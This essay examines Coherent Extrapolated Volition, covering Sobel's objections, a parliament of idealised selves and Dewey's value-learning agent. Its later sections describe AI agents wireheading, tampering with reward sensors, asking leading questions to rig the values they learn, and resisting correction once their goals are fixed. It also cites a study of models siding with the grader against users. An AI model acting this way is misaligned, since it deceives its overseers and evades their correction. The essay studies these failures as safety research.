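David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) compares idealisation to checking the batteries in a watch, which makes sense because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be no such reason to check. Muehlhauser and Williamson treat extrapolation as a way to track an independent fact about a person's good, which gives them a better reason to correct people's errors than most ideal advisor theorists have. But they never say what that fact is, so nobody could check the extrapolation against it. Mistakes also matter more here than in philosophy, because an AI might act on an absurd answer that would only lead a philosopher to revise a paper.

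### Too many voices

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concluded that it is "unworkable" to define well-being by what people would prefer if they were fully informed. Muehlhauser and Williamson consider four of his objections, the first of which is the problem of too many voices. What people care about changes over their lives, and would still change with full information. Extrapolating a person at different moments would therefore produce different informed versions of her, and these may give conflicting advice.

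Choosing the Mary of one particular day seems arbitrary. Combining the Marys of different days means comparing how much each one cares, which is the same problem as comparing Ann with Ben. The claim that all the Marys would agree needs an argument. The philosopher Michael Smith has offered one about moral and other reasons, claiming that fully rational people must converge because a rational desire is one that others could also see to be justified. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, doubts this. Two people with all the same information could prefer different kinds of painting, one Renaissance and the other modern, because each kind fits the values that person learned in childhood, and neither would have made a mistake. Mary at 20 and Mary at 70 could differ in the same way.

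Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, uses the example of a woman called Greenie to show that the problem arises even at a single moment. Greenie wants health, close relationships and a stimulating life, and she cares intensely about the environment. If she were fully informed and perfectly consistent, she could be a marine biologist, a green-technology banker or an eco-terrorist, and find any of these lives fulfilling. The biologist and the terrorist would be appalled by each other. Horne argues against deferring to whichever ideal self is closest to the present Greenie, because there are many ways to measure closeness, and because the reason for idealising her was that her present views might be wrong.

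In a comment on Muehlhauser and Williamson's post, Yudkowsky denied that there could be too many voices, and said the only limit was how many the available hardware could model. He pointed out that his 2004 essay had already proposed looking at a spread of possible outcomes. Better hardware would let the AI consult more Greenies, but the AI would still have to decide what to do when the biologist and the terrorist disagree. Yudkowsky recommended handling such disagreements with a parliament, the model that Muehlhauser and Williamson had adopted.

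### A parliament inside one person

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2009 that someone unsure which moral theory is right could imagine a parliament with delegates for each theory. Muehlhauser and Williamson apply the idea to one person. The AI simulates many versions of Mary, starting from different times in her life and developing along different paths. Some become delegates, who vote on proposals and trade votes. Muehlhauser and Williamson write that they would consider themselves better informed about their own values if they knew what their parliaments had decided. That is plausible, but Mary could think over the advice and reject it, whereas an AI might simply carry it out.

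Suppose the delegates are three versions of Mary, called A, B and C. Proposal X is to move abroad, and proposal Y is to quit her job to paint. The table gives the value each version places on each result, compared with changing nothing.

| What passes | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X only | 5 | −1 | −5 | −1 |
| Y only | −1 | 5 | −5 | −1 |
| Both | 4 | 4 | −10 | −2 |

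If the delegates vote on each proposal separately, both fail by two votes to one. But A can offer to support Y if B supports X. Both proposals then pass, A and B each gain 4, and C loses 10. If the numbers are comparable, trading has lowered the total from 0 to −2. If they are not, nobody can say whether trading has helped or harmed Mary, which is what the AI was meant to find out.

The deal is also unstable. C can offer to vote for X if A drops Y, which gives A 5 instead of 4 and limits C's loss to 5. That leaves B worse off than at the start, so B and C would both rather vote everything down. A and B would then have a reason to make their original deal again. Whatever the parliament decides, two of the three delegates would prefer something else. The outcome depends on who negotiates with whom, when they must stop, whether they can break their promises, and who gets a seat. If the designers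 add a fourth delegate with C's values, for example, A and B no longer have a majority, and Mary stays where she is.

Toby Newberry and Toby Ord developed the original idea in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021). They give each moral theory seats in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. They favour a voting rule under which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so even a small minority has something to bargain with. If Mary's parliament used this rule for each proposal, X and Y would each have a one-in-three chance of passing without a trade, and a two-in-three chance if A and B traded. Newberry and Ord also show that other approaches to moral uncertainty correspond to parliaments with different procedures. This helps in comparing the approaches, but it also means that calling something a parliament leaves most of its procedure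 unspecified. Mary's parliament has no such basis for allocating seats, because A and C are both people she could become, not rival theories of which one is more likely to be true.

The designers could avoid bargaining by letting the AI rank one result above another only if none of the versions disagrees. Adler proves that, for a group of moral advisors who might disagree in any way about three or more options, this is the only rule that produces a consistent ranking, respects unanimous views, gives every advisor equal weight, and compares two options solely by how the advisors rank those two. The rule avoids Arrow's impossibility theorem because the ranking may be incomplete. Adler's subject is moral goodness, but the same mathematics applies to versions of one person. In Mary's case, each pair of results in the table has at least two versions that disagree about it, so the AI would have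 no ranking. A cautious AI could then leave the decision to Mary, though it would have learned nothing about what to advise.

Horne also considers having the ideal selves vote. He suspects that some voting procedure could nearly always produce an answer and would tend to favour moderate options, so Greenie would probably not become a terrorist. His main objection is that she may not care about the result, because it would come from a complicated calculation over many ideal selves, who might have voted the same way for incompatible reasons. An AI could do the calculation for her, but that would not make her care about the result.

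Horne would instead let the present Greenie choose which ideal self to trust, if she could survey them all. This respects her freedom but leaves the decision to the person whose ignorance was the reason for extrapolating. Horne accepts that Greenie might look at the eco-terrorist and feel she had found what she was looking for all along. An AI that then helped her would endanger everyone else, so her choice could at most settle what is good for her.

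### Does the advisor have to live every life?

Two more of Sobel's objections assume that some lives can be judged properly only by someone who has lived them, and that living one life can prevent a person from experiencing another without bias. For example, someone who has spent decades as a soldier cannot then find out what it is like to have been a monk from the start. Sobel thinks the most plausible solution is to give the advisor amnesia. The advisor forgets each life before living the next, and gets all the memories back at the end.

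He then argues that this might not work. Suddenly remembering a monk's life, along with a thousand others, may be very unlike living it as a monk who knew nothing else, so the advisor might still misjudge that life. The process might also drive the advisor mad. Requiring the advisor to be sane may not help, because anyone who stayed sane through the process might be too different from Mary to speak for her.

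Muehlhauser and Williamson reply that the parliament does not use amnesia, since each delegate lives only one life. This answers both objections as Sobel states them, but does not challenge his premises. If people must live certain lives to judge them, then, as the two acknowledge, no delegate can compare all the lives open to Mary. The soldier, for example, has to vote on the monk's life without having lived it. Muehlhauser and Williamson hope that the delegates' partial knowledge would be enough for a good outcome, but they do not estimate how large the errors might be.

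Yudkowsky questions whether living a life makes someone a better judge of it. If he were a heroin addict, he would think heroin was a great idea, but he does not want an AI to treat that as a reason to give him some. He would rather judge possible experiences by his current values, including how much he now cares about satisfying desires he might acquire. Someone judging this way would not need amnesia, because they could examine a model of each life without living it.

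This reply is good for heroin but less convincing for having children or learning to love music, which also change what people want and which many would call an education. Someone judging by their current values may dismiss such changes out of ignorance. Yudkowsky admits that his reply only replaces one problem with another. The AI now needs a way to care about Mary's future selves without adopting all of their impulses, and he does not have one.

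Rosati doubted that an advisor who understood every life could have a point of view. In a review, Norlin (1995) explains her argument with the example of someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness. A person normally has to be a certain kind of person already to appreciate either life fully. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that they had no personality left on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an advisor is hard to imagine, but not that one is impossible. He adds that her arguments apply only if full information means everything there is to know, rather than everything the person is capable of knowing. Yudkowsky's original phrase "knew more" can be read in the more modest sense. His later version of CEV, in which people know everything the AI knows, is closer to what Rosati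 attacked.

Her other argument is that the advisor's concerns may mean nothing to the person. The advisor needs empathy to understand how much it hurts Mary's friends when she lists their faults. If Mary has no empathy, the advice may not matter to her, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order a chocolate pie because an imaginary self who loves chocolate recommends it. CEV has a partial answer, because it extrapolates people towards who they wish to be. Anthony, the sociopath who wishes he wanted to help others, has a reason to listen to an advisor with empathy, but a sociopath who is content as he is does not.

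### Better off dead

Sobel's final objection is that an advisor who had experienced a far better existence might think the ordinary person would be better off dead, as people sometimes say about living with severe brain damage. The advice is not always wrong, since death may occasionally be good for someone, but the advisor might be comparing Mary's life with its own instead of asking whether her life is good. Muehlhauser and Williamson concede that the parliament does not clearly avoid this problem.

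Yudkowsky thinks the bias arises because people judge gains and losses relative to what they already have, and losses typically feel about twice as large as equal gains. These judgments are inconsistent, so an AI would have to convert them into values for outcomes anyway. The AI would also give the advisor an accurate model of the ordinary person. The advisor would then no longer see an ordinary life as a terrible loss, and would recognise improvements to it as large gains.

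Loss aversion cannot be the whole explanation, however. Suppose the advisor's life is worth 100, Mary's is worth 60, and death is worth 0. If losses count double, Mary's life looks like a loss of 80 to the advisor, but death looks like a loss of 200, so the advisor would still tell her to live. It would prefer death only if it treated an ordinary life as a loss and death as neutral, or found an ordinary life degrading for some other reason. Giving the advisor an accurate model of Mary may help more, since it would then know how much she enjoys her life. But many people who dread brain damage already know that patients who have it can be cheerful.

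Another commenter thought the advisor would recommend raising Mary to its own level instead of killing her. The commenter argued that this should always be possible, because the AI had already made the same improvements to create the advisor. But improving a simulation does not prove that the AI could safely improve a living person. Even if it could, Mary might not want to become her advisor. The reply gives the advisor a better recommendation than death, but does not correct its low opinion of her current life.

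A parliament could reduce the bias by including versions of Mary who are only slightly wiser than she is. They would be less likely to despise her life, though they would know less about the alternatives. The designers would again have to decide how many seats each kind of delegate gets.

### Who are the delegates?

Muehlhauser and Williamson warn that if most of the lives open to Mary would drive her mad, choosing delegates at random could produce "a vote by the mad", so someone would have to screen the delegates. It is easy to justify excluding a delegate who can no longer reason, but much harder to justify excluding Greenie the eco-terrorist, who is informed, consistent and happy. Excluding her would require a standard of sanity that includes some moral views, which the designers would have to supply.

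Delegates might also pursue their own interests. One commenter suggested they could prolong the debate to stay alive, or argue for whatever would make the original person more like them. Others replied to Sobel that he was treating the advisor too much like a human being, since an AI could calculate someone's values without containing anything that might go mad. This would also remove the selfish delegates, but then no version of Mary would be speaking for her, and the answer would depend entirely on whether the AI's calculation was right.

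If the simulations are detailed enough to be selfish, they may also be detailed enough to matter morally. Giving each of eight billion people a parliament of 100 would require simulating 800 billion minds, not counting versions that were never seated. Some would have terrible lives, because a delegate has to live a terrible life to report what it is like. Muehlhauser and Williamson only briefly mention a possible responsibility to these minds.

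A commenter quoted Iain M. Banks's novel *The Hydrogen Sonata*, in which advanced civilisations face the same difficulty. They can predict most things with equations about groups, but some questions require simulating individuals in such detail that ending the simulation would amount to genocide. Some therefore run such simulations only if they intend never to stop them. An AI that followed this rule would have to keep Mary's delegates running indefinitely after they had voted.

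Yudkowsky wants the AI to use abstract models that predict Mary's experiences without having experiences themselves. He compares this to modelling things getting wet "without modeling any water", and says he has no good idea how to do it.

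## How could a machine pursue values it has yet to learn?

Even an AI with a sound method for working out what Mary values would need time to apply it, and would have to act sensibly in the meantime. Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) proposes a rule for acting while the right values are still unknown. Dewey builds up to this rule by describing three agents. The first maximizes reward, the second maximizes a fixed utility function, and the third, a "value learner", is uncertain which utility function is right and learns about it from experience. Each agent alternates between taking actions and receiving observations, and the record of both is its interaction history.

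### Why not simply reward the machine?

The first agent receives a number, its reward, with each observation and acts to maximize the total. Its designers try to ensure that reward arrives only when the agent does what they want. Dewey argues that this fails with a very capable agent, because the agent's goal is the reward, and doing what the designers want is only one way to get it. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a chess program that receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent program tries to win, but a much more intelligent one could alter its sensor to report 1 all the time. Researchers call this "wireheading", after rats that neglected food to stimulate their brains through a wire.

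Dewey's argument is about agents whose goal is reward by definition. A language model trained with rewards might instead learn to care about the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models on documents that changed what they believed the grader rewards, so that the grader's preferences conflicted with those of users or developers. The tendency to side with the grader rose during reinforcement learning. In a model deliberately trained to exploit its rewards, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86%, compared with 33% in the unmodified model. Training with rewards can therefore push a model towards Dewey's first agent even if nobody intended to build one.

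### Would a fixed goal be safer?

The second agent has a utility function that scores whole histories, and it chooses the action with the highest expected score. Dewey expects it not to change this function. If the function favours making tea, the agent compares possible futures by how much tea they contain. Rewriting the function to give every future the maximum score would not produce any more tea, so the agent has no reason to do it.

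Tim Tyler (2011) posted the abstract of a draft of the paper to an online discussion group, where Curt Welch objected that all such agents are really reward maximizers. Any physical machine needs hardware to calculate the expected score. Welch said one could think of it as two machines, one that calculates a number and another that picks actions to make the number large. The second would then have an incentive to tamper with the first.

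Dewey replied that the agent judges future outcomes by its current utility function and doesn't try to maximize the value its future function will output. A reward maximizer, by contrast, tries to maximize the reward it will be given. Dewey's reply is right about the agent he defined, and Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proved under some common assumptions that an agent able to rewrite its utility function would choose not to. Welch's objection still matters to engineers, who might try to build Dewey's agent and instead build one that maximizes its future function's output.

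The function's inputs pose a different problem. Another participant asked how to tell a machine to maximize temperature and not its perception of temperature. If the utility function scores a thermometer's reading, the agent can raise its score by holding a match under the thermometer, without changing the function. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau made the same point with an imaginary "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. They argued that an agent with a fixed goal would also use the box if it could tell only from its observations whether it had reached the goal.

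Hibbard proposes that the agent infer a model of the world from its history and score that model. He compares this to caring about his dogs when they are out of sight. He believes they are resting in the kitchen, and because he wants them to be well, he would avoid anything that gave him false beliefs about them. Similarly, an agent that remembers lighting the match would infer that the room is still cold. The score still depends only on the history, so the approach fits Dewey's second design. But the designers must describe what they care about before they know what the agent's model will look like, and their description may not match anything in it. Hibbard supports the approach with two worked examples but no general proof.

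### The value learner

A fixed utility function also has to be written by someone, and Muehlhauser and Helm argue that nobody can write a good one. Dewey's third agent starts with many candidate functions instead. It chooses the action a that maximizes

sum over h of P₁(h | past, a) × [sum over U of U(h) × P₂(U | h)].

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| a | An action the agent could take now | Ask which drink someone wants |
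| past | The history so far | A guest has sat down |
| h | A complete history: the past and one way it could continue | The agent asks, hears "tea" and pours tea |
| P₁ | The probability of h, given the past and the action | 0.5 |
| U | A candidate utility function | "The guest should get tea" |
| U(h) | How good h is according to U | 10, minus the cost of asking |
| P₂ | The probability that U is the right function, given everything in h | 1, because the guest said so |

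The inner sum averages the candidates' scores for one history, giving more weight to candidates that the history supports. The outer sum then averages those averages over the histories that might follow the action.

Suppose the guest is equally likely to want tea or coffee. The right drink scores 10, the wrong one scores 0, and asking subtracts 1. If the agent pours without asking, it never learns which function is right, so either drink has an expected score of 0.5 × 10 = 5. Asking lets it pour the right drink whatever the answer, for a score of 10 − 1 = 9, so it asks. If it were already 95% sure that the guest wanted tea, it would pour tea at once, because the expected score would be 9.5, which is more than 9.

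The agent asks because P₂ depends on the whole history, including answers it has not heard yet. If it judged its future actions by its present uncertainty, pouring tea after hearing "tea" would be worth only 5 − 1 = 4, and it would never ask. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, calls this mistake the naive "Cake or Death" problem, after an Eddie Izzard sketch, and warns that it is easy to make without noticing.

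Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that applies similar reasoning to requests in ordinary language. A language model lists what the user might mean and weights each possibility. The assistant then simulates the user's answers to a question, estimates how much they would improve its next action, and asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In a test on planning household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct it afterwards, it often acted first. Another language model simulated the users, whose intentions were fixed before the conversation began, so the assistant could misread what they wanted but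 could not change it.

### Can the agent steer what it learns?

An agent that learns its goals while pursuing them might try to learn goals that are easy to satisfy. According to the commentary *Value learners & wireheading*, Dewey answers in a footnote that the agent cannot deliberately raise the probability of a utility function as long as the probabilities are well-behaved. Similarly, seeing milk in the fridge tells you it is there, but deciding to look should not change how much milk you expect to find.

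To test the footnote, suppose asking now carries no penalty, and a satisfied tea drinker is worth 10 but a satisfied coffee drinker only 6. A neutral question is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. The agent could also ask a leading question that makes every guest say "tea".

| Question | Average P₂ for tea | Agent's expected score | Real value to guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.5 | 8 | 8 |
| Leading, and P₂ accepts the answer | 1 | 10 | 5 |
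| Leading, and P₂ ignores the answer | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |

If P₂ counts any answer of "tea" as proof that the person wants tea, the agent prefers the leading question and gives tea to everyone, including the half who wanted coffee. If P₂ also depends on how the agent got the answer, the leading question is useless and the agent asks neutrally. Dewey's formula permits either version of P₂, because the history includes the agent's own words.

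*Value learners & wireheading* shows why the formula cannot rule out the bad version. The inner sum depends only on h, so it is a utility function over histories. The value learner is therefore Dewey's second agent with a more complicated function, and P₂ is part of its goal even though it looks like a belief. The commentary suggests treating a design as flawed if its agent would gain from pressing a magic button that rewrites human brains.

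The footnote therefore also needs to require that, for every U, the expected value of P₂(U | h) is the same whatever the agent does. Armstrong calls this "conservation of expected ethics". Without it, an agent may also refuse to learn. In one of his examples, the agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and gives each a 50% chance of being what it should do. It can predict that it would hear "cake" if it asked. Asking is therefore worth 1, but if it doesn't ask, its probabilities stay at 50% and causing three deaths is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it doesn't ask.

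Everitt and Hutter turn the condition into a restriction on actions for an agent that learns from rewards. The agent predicts its reward in two ways: what its sensor will show, and what an accurate sensor would show, given the agent's uncertainty about the right utility function. It may take an action only if the predictions agree. This rules out tampering with the sensor so that it always shows 1, because the agent would be certain of that reading but not certain that an accurate sensor would show it. They prove that the restriction removes the incentive to wirehead. However, their model covers only a single action and reward, and the designers must supply suitable starting probabilities for the utility functions.

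But keeping the average fixed is not quite enough. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) describe a chess-playing agent that will play white or black depending on a coin toss and is supposed to want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it wants its own side to lose. The probability of wanting white to win is one half either way, so the average stays fixed. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the rule. Armstrong had found a similar gap in 2015 and proposed a stronger condition, that the average must stay the same given any fact. This rules out the reversal, because given that the coin assigns the agent white, reversing the rule changes which side it wants to win. He conceded that the condition might be too strong to be useful and that he did not know how to build an agent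 that meets it in general.

The 2020 paper calls a learning process "unriggable" if the agent cannot change the average, and "uninfluenceable" if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. Its main example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker, which is worth 10, or a doctor, which is worth 1. If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask. In a simulation where each step lowered the score by 0.1, an agent that could predict its mother's answer still walked over to hear it before collecting the banker's money. It scored 9.5, but would have scored 9.9 by going straight to the money. When both parents would say "doctor", it avoided them and went for the money anyway.

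Armstrong and colleagues can make any such process uninfluenceable by asking a hypothetical question. Suppose an agent is told to maximize whatever reward function someone will put in an envelope an hour from now. The agent could write that function itself, but it would gain nothing by doing so if it were told to maximize the function someone would have written had the agent never been switched on. The designers then have to define the hypothetical situation precisely, including what counts as asking a parent. They also lose some ability to correct the agent, because a process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable.

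Extrapolation is already hypothetical, because it concerns what Mary would want if she knew more. If it starts from Mary as she was before the AI could affect her, the AI cannot improve its score by persuading her to want something easy to provide. However, the AI may then ignore what she later learns from her own life, unless the extrapolation predicts that too.

### What is the evidence about extrapolated values?

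According to the abstract of Dewey's paper, a value learner can pursue any utility function, even one it does not initially know, if its designers tell it what counts as evidence about that function. P₂ specifies what counts as evidence, and Dewey leaves it to the designers to define, which is why Everitt and Hutter describe his proposal as "speculative or vague". His rule specifies how a machine should act while it is uncertain about human values, but not what would make one account of those values more likely than another. CEV needs an account of extrapolation to determine this. Mary's request for coffee is good evidence of what she wants now, but weaker evidence of what she would want if she knew the coffee would keep her awake.

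Even a machine's conclusions about what people want now depend heavily on how it interprets the evidence. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) studied a robot that helps someone build one of two shapes from blocks. Placing a block at the side is the only good move for the first shape, but one of two equally good moves for the second. If the robot assumes the person is acting as if alone, seeing this move doubles its odds on the first shape. Suppose the person wants the first shape, but the robot initially gives it a 30% probability. The move raises that to only 46%, so the robot completes the second shape, and nothing the person can do with their next block will stop it. A robot that expects people to choose moves partly to inform it can take the same move as a clear signal.

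De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that a machine needs to know why people want things in order to predict their values, and that utility functions leave this out. For example, Miriam gets a flu vaccine because she wants to avoid flu. A utility function can give a number to each outcome but cannot show that she wants the vaccine only to avoid flu, so a machine watching her might conclude that she enjoys injections. A machine that also records her reasons can predict her attitude to things she has never encountered. Similarly, de Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom.

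The reasons also help with the simplest kind of extrapolation. Suppose avoiding flu is worth 100 to Miriam and she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 5%, so the vaccine is worth 15 to her. If she learned that it had no effect, it would be worth nothing, and the machine could work this out without asking her. A value learner could use such reasoning in P₂, so this is no objection to Dewey's formula. But this reasoning only revises what people want as a means to something else. CEV also depends on what people would want if they were more like who they wish to be, which may change the things they want for their own sake. De Font-Reaulx ends by asking whether an AI should help someone smoke if they would quit knowing the risks, and leaves the answer to future work by engineers and philosophers.

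*The Specification Trap* (2025) criticises a related family of designs for assuming that there is a human utility function to find. The same criticism applies to Dewey's design, because P₂ divides all of its probability among the candidate functions and leaves none for the possibility that a person has no utility function. If no candidate fits, the agent may still become confident in the least bad one, and it always has a best action. Yudkowsky wanted CEV to stop visibly if humanity wanted nothing coherent, so designers who used a value learner would have to add that outcome.

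Muehlhauser saw the lack of a definition of human values as the main obstacle. In a 2012 dialogue with Muehlhauser, Hibbard argued that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity could learn human values. Muehlhauser answered that "capability does not imply motivation", and that nobody knew precisely what to motivate the machine to do. When they discussed the instruction to learn human values and maximize their satisfaction, Muehlhauser asked whether "human" includes infants or people with heavily augmented minds. He also asked whether "values" means signals in the brain's reward system or the result of some extrapolation and, if the latter, what the algorithm is.

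In his own sketch of CEV, a seed AI works out the extrapolated values and its successor acts on them. Dewey's value learner does both at once, which gives it a motive to prefer values that are easy to satisfy. A seed AI whose only goal was to get the answer right would have no such motive, but its designers would still have to define a right answer. If they judged the answer by how well the successor satisfied its new utility function, the seed AI could choose a function that is satisfied when everyone lies on the ground. If the seed AI unintentionally chose the wrong values, the successor would be like Dewey's second agent, with a fixed goal and no reason to let anyone change it.
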